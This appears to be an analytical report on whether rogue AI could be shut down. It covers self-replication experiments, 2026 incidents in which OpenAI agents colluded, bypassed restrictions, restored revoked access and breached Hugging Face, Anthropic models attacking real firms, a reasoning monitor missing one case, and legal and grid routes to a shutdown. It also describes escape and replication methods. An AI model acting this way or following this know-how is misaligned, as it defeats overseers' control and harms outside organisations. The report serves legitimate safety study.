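AI developers may also be able to stop more agents than any single owner could. On 15 April 2026 Anthropic's Claude models had elevated error rates for almost three hours, both in Anthropic's own products and in the service that other companies' software uses. Anthropic has more than 300,000 business customers, according to CRN. An agent that relies on Claude can do little without it, so in an emergency Anthropic could stop agents belonging to thousands of organisations.

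That power does not extend to open-weight models. Companies also have commercial reasons to avoid relying on one developer. Corey Kirkendoll, who runs a Texas technology services company, told CRN that customers should "never let a single vendor become a single point of failure". If customers follow this advice, their agents may switch to another model when the first developer cuts them off.

### Sourbut's argument about dependence

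People who have the authority and the means to switch a system off may still decide not to. Officials at Britain's Foreign Office asked the AI researcher Oliver Sourbut whether people could "just unplug" AI if it became too dangerous. His published reply, *Can't we just unplug it?*, describes six properties that make a system hard to switch off. Most concern the system's abilities, such as acting too fast for people to respond or copying itself, but people's dependence on the system requires only that it be useful.

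Sourbut reasons that people build other things on top of a useful system, so removing it damages those things too. This makes shutdown less attractive for everyone and gives the people who rely on the damaged services a reason to resist it. Sourbut therefore asks who the "we" in the officials' question is, since the people a shutdown would harm may not be the ones who fear the AI, and may not agree that the danger is real. He compares this with climate policy, where countries struggle to give up fossil fuels even though the danger is fairly clear. He expects agreement to be harder still when the danger is ambiguous, as it probably would be early in a rogue AI incident.

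He also expects resistance from people who are emotionally attached to an AI system or worried about its welfare, perhaps as much as from people who depend on it economically.

Estimates of outage costs suggest how strong the economic resistance might be. New Relic, which sells monitoring software, puts the average cost of a serious outage at $1.85 million an hour, Haranas reports. Splunk, which sells similar products, puts it at about $900,000. Both companies benefit when customers fear outages, and costs may not rise in proportion to an outage's length. But even at Splunk's rate, one company would lose over $21 million in a day, and an official who shut down a whole cloud region would impose such losses on many companies at once.

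### How well people managed without the cloud

*Microsoft outage disrupts Valley agencies, but emergency services continue* (Caffrey, 2026) reports that emergency crews in the Phoenix area lost email and other communications when Microsoft's services failed in November 2026, but kept answering emergency calls. Other services did less well. Slashdot, quoting Ars Technica, describes doctors who could not send patients important medication updates, and people who could not make bank transfers because they never received their verification codes. A sheriff's office in Colorado said the outage made it difficult for people to post bond for prisoners.

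Such dependence can be hard to see in advance. The banks' own payment systems may have been working perfectly, but a transfer also needed a message that could not get through. An official who checked a list of Microsoft's customers before ordering a shutdown could easily have missed this dependence.

Power supplies also involve hidden dependence. In October 2026 a fault in an underground cable cut the main power to one of Google's London data centres, and a misconfigured industrial controller contributed to the failure. Haranas reports that the outage lasted about six hours and affected hospitals, courts and banks including HSBC and Lloyds. It resembled the cascades that Buldyrev and colleagues modelled, but stopped well short of collapse.

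Earlier incidents had similarly mixed results. Ports relaxed customs rules for Maersk and American water plants switched to manual operation, but the NHS had to cancel appointments during WannaCry. Organisations seem to manage when staff still know another way to do the work and someone is willing to relax the rules temporarily. These cases give some reason to doubt that dependence makes a short shutdown impossible. They are much weaker evidence about a shutdown lasting weeks, since most of the cloud outages ended within about a day.

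None of these cases fully tests Sourbut's argument, because nobody had to decide to cause the cloud outages. People coped until service returned. In a rogue AI incident, someone would have to cause the disruption deliberately and take the blame for it, perhaps without being able to say when it would end.

A few decisions come closer to the cases that concern Sourbut, in which many people must agree about a danger they cannot yet see. During WannaCry, some NHS trusts disconnected themselves without being infected, so frightened organisations do not always hesitate to disconnect. After its outage, AWS disabled the automation behind its database addresses worldwide, although it called that kind of automation "crucial" in its own review. But AWS could decide alone, and the NHS trusts faced a threat that was already locking computers around them.

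He suggests reducing the problem by either avoiding dependence on powerful systems that have not proved safe or planning in advance how to limit the harm from shutting them down. Ordinary advice on outages already covers much of this planning. International Business Times' *When the Cloud Goes Down* (2026) recommends that organisations map what they depend on, keep backups, plan how to work offline and test their recovery.

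However, some common protections against outages could make containment harder. When a company sets up its AI system to move automatically to another provider if the first one fails, the system becomes more reliable but also harder for anyone to stop. Manual fallbacks, such as a hospital's ability to work from paper records for two days, make a shutdown less disruptive without making the AI system harder to stop. Governments that want both reliable services and a practical way to shut an AI system down would therefore do better to pay for manual fallbacks than for more copies of the system.

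## Laboratory tests of AI self-replication

A cloud provider can shut down a rogue AI only on its own machines. The provider could not reach working copies that the AI had set up elsewhere. The ability to make such copies is known as self-replication. Sourbut, who lists copying among the properties that make a system hard to switch off, also helped to build an early test of this ability.

In *RepliBench* (2025), Black, Stickland and colleagues divided the ability to self-replicate into four areas: obtaining resources, extracting model weights, setting up a copy on new hardware and keeping it running for a long time. They tested five leading models on 86 tasks and concluded that none was yet a credible threat, although the models succeeded at many of the tasks and were improving rapidly. In 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least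 once in ten tries. This standard is lenient, because a model can meet it by succeeding in only 7% of its tries.

RepliBench also scored each task separately, so the models never had to complete the whole process. Small error rates compound over a long process, so a model that gets each of ten steps right 90% of the time completes all ten only 35% of the time.

### Complete copies on prepared machines

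A year later, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reported tests of the whole process, done for Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI abilities. The researchers told each model to break into a particular machine and leave a working AI model running there, all without human help. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6% of its attempts, compared with 81% for Claude Opus 4.6, released nine months later.

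| Model tested | Model it copied | Success rate, leaving out refusals | Success rate, counting refusals as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 81% | 73% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0% | 0% |
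| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 33% | 27% |

The column that leaves out refusals is more relevant to a rogue AI, since responders would not have to contain a system that refuses to copy itself. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, so current models could probably do better under the same conditions than these figures show.

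However, the researchers had the Claude and GPT models install Qwen3.5-122B, an open-weight model, instead of copying themselves, because the models had no access to their own weights, which their developers keep private. The 81% therefore measures how well Opus 4.6 can install another developer's model. A rogue Claude would have to obtain its own weights before it could copy itself, or else install a weaker model.

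In one run, Qwen3.6-27B spread copies of itself from a rented machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, after a single initial instruction. In a separate series of tests, copies of the larger Qwen model produced further copies in only 6–9% of attempts.

Even with a success rate of 6%, a system that can keep trying might manage to copy itself. It would need about 17 attempts on average to make one copy, which would take less than a day at an hour per attempt. Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intruder. But failed attempts might set off an alarm sooner, and the experiment had no alarms.

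The targets were also much easier than most real ones. Each had a single planted flaw that was simple to exploit, login details that were unusually easy to find, and none of the defences a company would normally have. Each had processors powerful enough to run the model, which few servers on the internet have. Air and colleagues think finding suitable machines would probably be the main obstacle outside the laboratory, but they did not test whether the models could find them.

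File size is another obstacle. Qwen3.5-122B takes up about 119 gigabytes, more than 300 million times as much as the Slammer worm. Outside experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* said that moving so much data around a monitored company network would probably look suspicious. One of them, Watkins, was more worried about criminals using AI agents to speed up ordinary attacks. Air and colleagues agree that copying leaves visible signs, but note that organisations working with AI often transfer large models for legitimate reasons. Copying would therefore be easier to notice in a hospital than in a data centre used by AI developers.

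### Copying without an instruction

The Palisade experiment tested whether models can copy themselves when told to, not whether they would do so unprompted. Zhang, Yu and colleagues studied unprompted replication in *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025), where agents had to keep a service running or spread its workload across machines. According to Air and colleagues, more than half of the models tried to replicate under such pressure. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) describes a similar test, in which the instructions did not mention replication and agents had to notice problems such as an overloaded service for themselves.

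Ordinary cloud software also adds copies when demand rises, so these attempts are weak evidence that a model would try to escape. The agents already had permission to use the machines, and in a real company the owner could see the extra copies and delete them. The tests are more informative about automated infrastructure, where an agent authorized to add computing capacity can copy itself without breaking into anything.

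Other evidence on unprompted copying is mixed. Air and colleagues cite an experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues in which Claude 3 Opus copied its weights out in 35–80% of trials, after training on documents that described plans to retrain it to comply with harmful requests. Without that training, the rate was 0.5%. Britain's AI Security Institute saw no spontaneous attempts in its tests, though success rates rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. Even without spontaneous attempts, there is a danger that a person could tell a model to copy itself and then lose control of the copies.

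### Running a model on television boxes

The machines in the Palisade experiment had the kind of processors found mainly in data centres. In October 2026, Zhou and Freeman, who both work at Anthropic, asked in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* whether AI models could self-replicate on cheap household devices instead.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, reports an experiment in which a model with 26 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) ran slowly across 15 television boxes that cost about $55 each. No single box could have held the model.

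A separate experiment tested whether an AI worm could spread across eight cloud machines that imitated household devices. The researchers started the worm on one machine and told it to set up a working model on the others. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the only open-weight model to reach all eight, and did so in four of five trials. Models with up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them.

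This seems to conflict with the Palisade experiment, in which a model with 27 billion parameters copied itself across four machines. But that model was also unreliable, failing in two-thirds of its attempts on a single target, and it had much better hardware.

Gregory Kurtzer, who runs the software company CIQ, called the Anthropic experiment "engineered to succeed". He noted that the researchers' own software launched the AI programs, that their instructions were to spread, and that the target machines did not require a password. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) also reports that the tests left out some security steps. Critics cited in The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) add that the model controlling the worm did not run on the devices the worm was spreading to.

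That last criticism is the most serious, because it means the two experiments do not show that one model can both spread across a network and run on television boxes. The model that spread was larger than the one that ran on the boxes. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. Even then, a small model would have matched it only in the simplified test.

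The researchers also expect a network of this kind to grow slowly, with the number of infected devices doubling every few days, whereas Slammer's doubled within seconds. At one doubling every three days, the network would take two months to grow from one device to a million. The growth rate might not stay constant, though. In the experiments, later generations of copies could use what earlier ones had learned, and success at setting up a model rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84%.

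### The forecast of an internet-wide botnet

A month before these results, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a much larger claim in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay that proposes slowing AI development. He discussed a group of OpenAI agents that had attacked the AI company Hugging Face and other targets during a test. He worried that in 6 to 12 months a similar group "could be capable of taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet", and put the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars. He was describing what more capable agents could do if they were as badly misaligned as the OpenAI ones, not what he expects to happen.

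Many security specialists were unconvinced. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, gave the most concrete objection in Sabin (2026), *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*. An operator pays little to run an ordinary botnet after hijacking the devices, but AI agents also need a model and computing power, which Lee called "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". The developer of a commercial model can monitor agents that use it and cut them off, and if the agents use an open-weight model instead, someone has to pay for the computing.

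The television boxes are a partial answer to Lee, because their owners would be paying for the computing without knowing it. But a system that avoids both commercial models and rented machines is still limited to a small, slow model, at least until small models improve.

Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify objected that the internet consists of many different networks and technologies, so a single takeover is hard to imagine. She thought it more useful to ask what "take over" means in practice. This variety limited older worms, each of which depended on particular flaws in particular software, but it may limit an AI system less. In Zhou and Freeman's tests, a model with only 9 billion parameters got an AI model running on 8 of 9 types of hardware. However, those tests involved setting up a model, so they are weak evidence about whether an AI could break into nine types of device.

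Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel replied that agents would need to compromise only a few widely used software suppliers to have a global effect. NotPetya and the faulty CrowdStrike update support this. Jack Nelson of the software company Ivanti added that thousands of agents could cause serious disruption without making perfect decisions. Neither reply is enough to support the claim about the entire internet, but they make a strong case for a smaller disaster, such as many companies losing their systems at once.

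Ciaran Martin, the former British cybersecurity chief, said the forecast was "not a credible warning". He complained in Johnson (2026), *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*, that Amodei had not explained how the agents would break into so many systems, how the botnet would survive or how it would escape the police. The last point is the weakest, because police took years to disrupt several botnets run by people they could arrest.

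The October experiments did not change Martin's mind. He told Reuters, in a report carried by Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026), that running a small model on cheap televisions was not a security crisis. He called the work interesting but said it had "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration". His criticism fairly describes the gap between the experiments and Amodei's forecast, but it is less fair to Zhou and Freeman, who state near the start of their write-up that spread may be slow and that small models still make mistakes.

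Others took the results more seriously. Zhengxiong Li, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Denver, said an AI that can spread across many devices without a central service might be hard to contain. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University thought the scenario was worth considering after the incidents of the previous three months, but cautioned that nobody yet knows how likely it is.

### A few data centres or millions of devices

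Much of this disagreement arises because people have different models in mind. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over safety concerns, told CBS News that people could not unplug a leading model because it would copy itself to thousands of other computers. Matt Tait, who used to work for the British intelligence agency GCHQ, put the chance of Anthropic's most capable models running "in the wild" at zero, because they need what are in effect supercomputers, which are found almost exclusively in data centres.

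Tait is probably right about household devices. Nolan reports that some leading models may have more than 5 trillion parameters. At the ratio of parameters to boxes in the television box experiment, a single copy of a model that size would need nearly 2,900 boxes and would almost certainly run too slowly to be useful. But a copy could still run outside its developer's own data centres, on computing power rented or stolen from someone else's.

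A small model can be hidden in many more places. BadBox 2.0 alone infected over 10 million devices, enough for more than 600,000 copies if they were all as powerful as Anthropic's television boxes, though many may not be. The model would also need good connections between the devices. If its parts were in 15 different homes, each step of its work would have to cross the internet, and switching off one box might stop the model until another box replaced it. Faster home connections would speed up each step, but switching off a box might still stop the model.

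The two kinds of system could also be stages of the same outbreak. Geo News reports that Anthropic suggested small models on household devices might reach processors in data centres. Defenders would then have a better chance of noticing them, but cutting them off there would leave the household copies running.

More connected devices would give a small model more places to run, but there are already plenty. Small models have quickly become more capable, and if that continues, self-replication could become harder to contain even if the number of devices stopped growing. Concentrating the most powerful processors in a few data centres makes containment easier, provided that capable models continue to need them.

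None of these experiments tested a model on a real network against people trying to stop it. They measured some of the factors that determine how fast copies spread, but not how quickly defenders would remove them. If the number of infected devices doubled every three days without intervention, defenders would have to remove each infection within about four days, on average, to make the outbreak shrink. A company with a security team might manage that, but the owner of a television box probably would not.

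## What the AI incidents of 2026 showed about detection and response

In 2026, AI agents broke into other organisations' computers during training or testing by their developers. Most of the evidence comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, which have the fullest records of the incidents but also an interest in how their failures look.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit security flaws. It had turned off many of its usual safeguards to measure their full ability. The agents were supposed to work separately and offline. Instead they exchanged messages through a service their tests shared, went online to look for answers and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, by 13 July the agents had run code on 41 Hugging Face servers and copied four private code repositories.

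Hugging Face noticed the breach before OpenAI did. OpenAI (2026) acknowledges that Hugging Face's security team and AI agents detected and stopped the activity on Hugging Face's servers. But when Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, it did not know which model was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The next day OpenAI got in touch as an ordinary customer to find out whether the breach had affected its data. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate odd activity in its own network, and on 20 July it discovered that the intruders were its own agents. The investigation had led to an account on another company's service where the agents had stored files, including login details that Hugging Face recognised from the attack.

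Hugging Face could shut the agents out of its servers but could not stop the models, and OpenAI, which could, did not know that it needed to. Meanwhile, the agents spent another six days breaking into OpenAI's systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents could read 956 stored secrets, including login details for part of OpenAI's security monitoring.

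OpenAI had also missed earlier signs. In late May an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages and using the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to the security tests, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop them. The agents then overloaded the shared service until it failed. On 5 July staff revoked the agents' access and took the service offline, later rebuilding it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) admits that the leaders of the response did not understand that the agents had been working together. Testing resumed on 7 July, and a day later the agents were again exchanging messages and using the internet.

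Gruetzemacher's warning about lifting restrictions too early fits this case well. The rebuild erased the agents' messages, but OpenAI kept running a model it had trained while agents were using the earlier message system, and the model may have learned from that. On 19 July, agents running a different model found files left over from the earlier break-ins and used them to regain administrator access.

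Once OpenAI understood the problem, it quickly stopped the tests responsible. By 23 July it believed it had locked away the weights and shut down everything that used that family of models. It then found one more version, which it shut down on 29 July, ten days after the alert. That version was little used, so the delay may reflect low priority more than difficulty. Still, OpenAI initially missed it even though all these models were on its own systems.

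OpenAI has software that checks models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it was not monitoring these tests. The company says the current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, although recognising a known incident is easier than recognising a new one. In June, the tests continued because nobody saw enough reason to stop them. OpenAI has since changed its rule for the most severe alerts, so responders must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

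OpenAI let three outside researchers spend six days at the company investigating the agents' behaviour. Two were from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one was from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 took part in the attack, according to Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

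*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) states that the investigation covered 26 June to 13 July, while Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the investigators to examine only 7 to 13 July. Both periods end six days before OpenAI's decisive alert, so the investigation provides little evidence about how well the company responded. CrowdStrike helped check OpenAI's main findings, but it did so as a paid adviser.

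### The wiki incident and OpenAI's notices

Another group of OpenAI agents had already found a way to cooperate on the public internet. They were doing ordinary web research and were allowed to read websites but not write on them. tbreak reports that they first posted on DSEwiki, a German wiki for programmers, on 24 May, and that activity rose sharply in June. The wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The agents added roughly 17,000 posts, sharing answers and ways around their restrictions, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

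A moderator noticed and began deleting the pages. According to TechSpot, one agent detected the deletions and prepared a backup page for the others. Like Hugging Face, the moderator could clean up the site but could not stop the agents.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, points out that the wiki had visitors from OpenAI's IP addresses just before the activity ended. He concludes that OpenAI knew about the wiki activity before the attack on Hugging Face, and criticises the company for leaving it out of the outside investigation. The public found out on 4 September, when researchers from the Nightingale Collective published their findings. The next day, OpenAI admitted that it had not disclosed the incident and promised rules for reporting such behaviour.

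The researchers could reconstruct the deleted pages because the wiki kept its edit history. They soon found signs of agents on 23 more sites. But Sydney Von Arx, who led the work, said in a report carried by Euronext that "we have no idea how much is out there". Helmut Leitner, who hosts six of the affected wikis, said OpenAI had not contacted him.

TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reports that by 26 September OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations about its agents' activity. Four were Australian government bodies, according to Zahn's *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents*. OpenAI was still searching about 50 petabytes of data for other cases, which it said could take months. Prokerala's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026) reports that the company still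 considered Hugging Face the most serious case it had found. OpenAI said that some models had merely used the internet in unintended ways, so the number of notices is not a count of break-ins.

The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, searched its records after the other incidents became public. On 5 October it announced that agents it believed to be OpenAI's had edited its wikis without approval and had tried and failed to exploit a note-taking tool. Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) reports that the agents' traffic may have contributed to a partial outage in May. Wikimedia found no evidence that the agents had compromised its systems or data. Its staff presumably had to deal with the outage when it happened, but the foundation did not publicly connect it with AI agents until about five months later.

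### Anthropic's review of its own tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own security tests. According to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 test runs on 23 July and within a day had found three incidents, the earliest from April. Claude models had been told to break into fictional targets in a simulation without internet access. But Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests, had misunderstood each other, and the test machines were online.

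In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, and got into a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real. Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package on PyPI, a public library from which programmers and automated systems install software. PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour, but it had already run on 15 systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model then entered more of that company's systems.

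Anthropic notified the three organisations on 27 July. It could reach only two of them at first, and neither had noticed anything. Anthropic and Irregular hadn't noticed either, so they hadn't stopped the runs.

Anthropic also missed a fourth incident in its first search. In August, while collecting records for an outside investigation by METR, it found test runs it had overlooked. In one of them, from January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to find a way to abandon its task. In a later assessment, Anthropic reported that a much wider search of about 481 million records found no other case as serious.

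Anthropic then tested whether its newer monitoring would have caught the three original incidents. Monitors that can block an action as it happens reliably detected this kind of behaviour. But a monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model kept describing its surroundings as simulated. OpenAI's proposed safeguards also rely heavily on reading models' reasoning, so this failure is a reason to be cautious about them.

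METR's agreement with Anthropic is broader than the terms of the OpenAI investigation. It runs for eight weeks at first and gives METR access to records from outside the period of the incidents. It also lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information. METR will examine all four cases.

### Is "rogue" the right word?

PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026), like much of the other coverage, refers to OpenAI's "rogue models". The objection to "rogue" is that the systems were following instructions to attack something, in tests with lax security. Anthropic took a similar view of its own incidents in July, calling them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It saw no evidence that any model had pursued a goal of its own, and said none had copied itself out or deliberately tried to escape.

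Some later experiments support this view. When Anthropic reran parts of the Opus 4.7 incident with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model continued much less often. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT.

When Anthropic reran the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the targets were real, the model kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. Even the research model that had stopped by itself continued in most reruns. Anthropic now says it relied too much on what the models said they believed. It attributes the incidents to biased reasoning and recklessness, but still finds no sign that the models had goals beyond the assigned task or tried to evade oversight.

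OpenAI's agents are harder to describe as obedient. Nobody had told them to work together or attack another company, and some noted in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised before going ahead. Others refused to take part. The incident fits RAND's definition of loss of control, which does not depend on motive, because for more than a week human oversight failed to constrain the agents. It does not fit the stricter definition in the International AI Safety Report, because OpenAI could regain control without extreme cost once it knew what was happening.

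The agents also restored connections that OpenAI had closed, apparently to finish their tasks. An AI system can therefore undo a containment measure without having any goal of its own.

### What connection contributed

| Incident | When it happened | Who noticed first | Time until the developer identified it | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face | About 9 days | Hugging Face shut the agents out, then OpenAI stopped the tests |
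| DSEwiki | From 24 May | A site moderator | Disputed | It stopped after visits from OpenAI's addresses |
| Anthropic's first three | From April | PyPI's security systems for the harmful package, otherwise Anthropic | Up to 3 months | The runs ended, one because the model stopped itself |
| Anthropic's fourth | January | Anthropic | About 7 months | The run ended |

In Anthropic's case, a mistaken internet connection turned a closed exercise into an attack on outsiders. The company believes that none of its incidents would have happened if the tests had been offline as planned. This is good evidence that isolation matters, but weaker evidence that the growth of the internet makes AI harder to contain, since the same mistake would have exposed outsiders ten years ago too.

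The PyPI package is better evidence about the effects of network connections. Mythos 5 had no information about the security company and reached it only because the company's scanner automatically installed new packages. PyPI's central role also limited the damage, because removing the package stopped anyone else from installing it from there. Connections helped investigators too. OpenAI and Hugging Face realised that they were dealing with the same incident by comparing login details, and the wiki's public history exposed activity that OpenAI had kept quiet about.

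The evidence of weak detection is strong because detection failed at both developers and at several of the affected organisations. These incidents are probably not typical of AI use in general, since the developers had removed safeguards for many of the tests, but they also include only the cases that somebody eventually found.

None of the incidents tested whether people could remove an AI system running on computers its developer didn't control. The agents ran code on other companies' machines, but their developers still held the model weights and could stop the agents by ending the runs. Amodei's forecast of a lasting botnet assumes that agents could survive without their developers running them, which these agents never had to do. If a copy were running elsewhere, its developer would be in much the same position as Hugging Face was in July. It could protect its own servers but would depend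 on finding whoever could switch the model off.

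## Studies and exercises on shutting down a rogue AI

None of the 2026 incidents required anyone to shut down an AI system on computers outside its developer's control. Researchers have studied who would have the power to do so, and US officials have rehearsed such a crisis in a tabletop exercise. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) examined the most obvious method, cutting off the electricity, and concluded that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could do this both quickly and legally.

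### The six-rung ladder

Colgan and colleagues, writing for a climate and energy research group at Brown University, describe a ladder of six possible responses. Cutting the power comes last because it is the least precise and costs the most.

| Rung | Action | Who would have to act | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor the system | Its developer or the company using it | The AI hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
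| 2 | Voluntarily disconnect it and withdraw its login details | Developer or cloud provider | The AI has accounts that nobody knows about |
| 3 | Shut down the model | Developer | Copies already run on machines the developer does not control |
| 4 | Shut down the data centre | The data centre's operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
| 5 | Force others to cut the network connections | Internet carriers, exchanges and the data centre's landlord | Many private companies must act, one missed connection is a problem, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
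| 6 | Cut off grid power | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the AI uses computers abroad |

OpenAI's agents had already exposed weaknesses on the first two rungs. The third rung worked because OpenAI still ran the models.

Colgan and colleagues illustrate how the third rung could fail with a hypothetical mid-sized company that adapts a leading developer's model for security work and runs it in rented data centre space. The licence gives the developer no control over the adapted version. Over several weeks, the AI breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospital systems, while sending the company false records. The developer cannot switch the AI off, and the company does not know that it needs to. But the AI is running on hardware that officials could identify.

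Colgan and colleagues think cutting the power would be most useful in a moderately severe case like this one. In a catastrophe, officials might quickly disregard the legal obstacles. In a smaller incident, the developer or the data centre could probably handle it.

The six options can fail for the same reasons. If nobody notices the AI, for example, nobody will try any of the other five. Colgan and colleagues add that a capable system could cause several failures on purpose, by deceiving or threatening the people who would order a shutdown. If each option had an even chance of failing, independently of the others, all six would fail only once in 64 cases. Because the failures have common causes, the chance that all six fail could be far higher.

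They also concede that pulling the plug is unlikely to work if the AI can re-establish itself elsewhere faster than people can detect it and issue an order. They write that some agents already seem able to move quickly to almost any device. The laboratory tests support a weaker claim, because the machines had few defences and only small models ran on household devices. Even so, a model in Palisade's experiment copied itself across four countries in under three hours, while OpenAI needed about nine days to discover that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face.

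### Backup power

Data centres have equipment to keep them running when the grid fails. *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, from NERC, the body that oversees the reliability of North America's grid, describes the usual setup, in which batteries take over instantly and last long enough for a generator to start. Some designs use a heavy spinning wheel instead of batteries.

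On 10 July 2024, a power line fault caused a series of brief voltage drops in an area with many data centres. Data centres using about 1,500 megawatts switched themselves to backup power. About 1,260 megawatts of that demand stayed off the grid for hours, mostly because some sites are set to remain on backup after repeated disturbances until staff reconnect them by hand.

A larger event followed in Northern Virginia on 22 July 2026. According to PJM, which runs the grid there and in other parts of the eastern United States, data centres using about 3,800 megawatts disconnected from the grid without warning. That was nearly 4% of PJM's total demand. Operators brought the imbalance back within permitted limits in nine minutes.

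The grid could therefore probably cope if officials disconnected one data centre, but the computers inside would probably keep running. It is unclear from these incidents how long they could run, because the grid was available again whenever the sites were ready to reconnect. The generators would eventually run out of fuel if authorities managed to stop deliveries, but a rogue AI trying to copy itself elsewhere might need only a few hours.

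Some new data centres may not depend on the grid at all. Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026) reports that data centres worldwide had about 2 gigawatts of their own gas generation in operation and another 114 gigawatts planned, with almost 90% of the projects in the United States. Marshall's *Data centers increasingly turn to off-grid gas* (2026) cites a separate analysis by the tracking firm Cleanview, which found that 30% of planned data centre capacity would use power built by the developers themselves. Developers may never build some of these plants. If they do, less interconnection would in that case make containment harder, because the grid operator would have nothing to cut off. Officials could try to stop the gas supply instead, but they would have to find another company with the means and the legal right to act.

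### Who could order a shutdown

US electricity law was not written for cases where an industrial site must be disconnected urgently, or where a computing facility acts on its own and endangers people thousands of miles away, according to Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026). Officials might eventually get a court order, but the court case might give the AI enough time to copy itself to another site. Colgan and colleagues consider the courts the realistic route if the companies involved will not act voluntarily, and regard a grid disconnection as "at best a weak backstop".

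Combs (2026), in *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres*, reports on an October order by the US government that let a power distributor direct large customers to their backup supplies if necessary. This partly qualifies the claim that the law offers no quick route to a shutdown, since an emergency order can take a data centre off the grid. But the order relies on the customers having another source of power, and a shutdown would have to deal with that source too.

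Faster legal powers would carry their own risks, because cutting a data centre's power would stop the work of every other company renting space there, even if the alarm were false. An order aimed at one customer's machines would do less harm but would require help from someone inside the building.

Colgan and colleagues complain that current policy proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to carry out that decision. One proposal in Congress comes from Representative Ted Lieu of California, whose office calls the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents "warning shots". According to DW, Lieu's "kill switch" would involve the company responsible disabling or slowing down the technical processes that the rogue system needs, rather than using a physical switch.

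Such a rule would suit an incident like OpenAI's, where the developer was running the models itself. It would help less in Colgan's imagined case, because the developer does not control the adapted model and the company that does is looking at false records.

OpenAI also wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). These could stop an agent without waiting for a manager or a judge to decide. But Axios notes that powerful AI systems run across many computers, so there is "no single plug to pull", and an automatic procedure can only shut down the machines it can reach.

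### Three measures with worldwide reach

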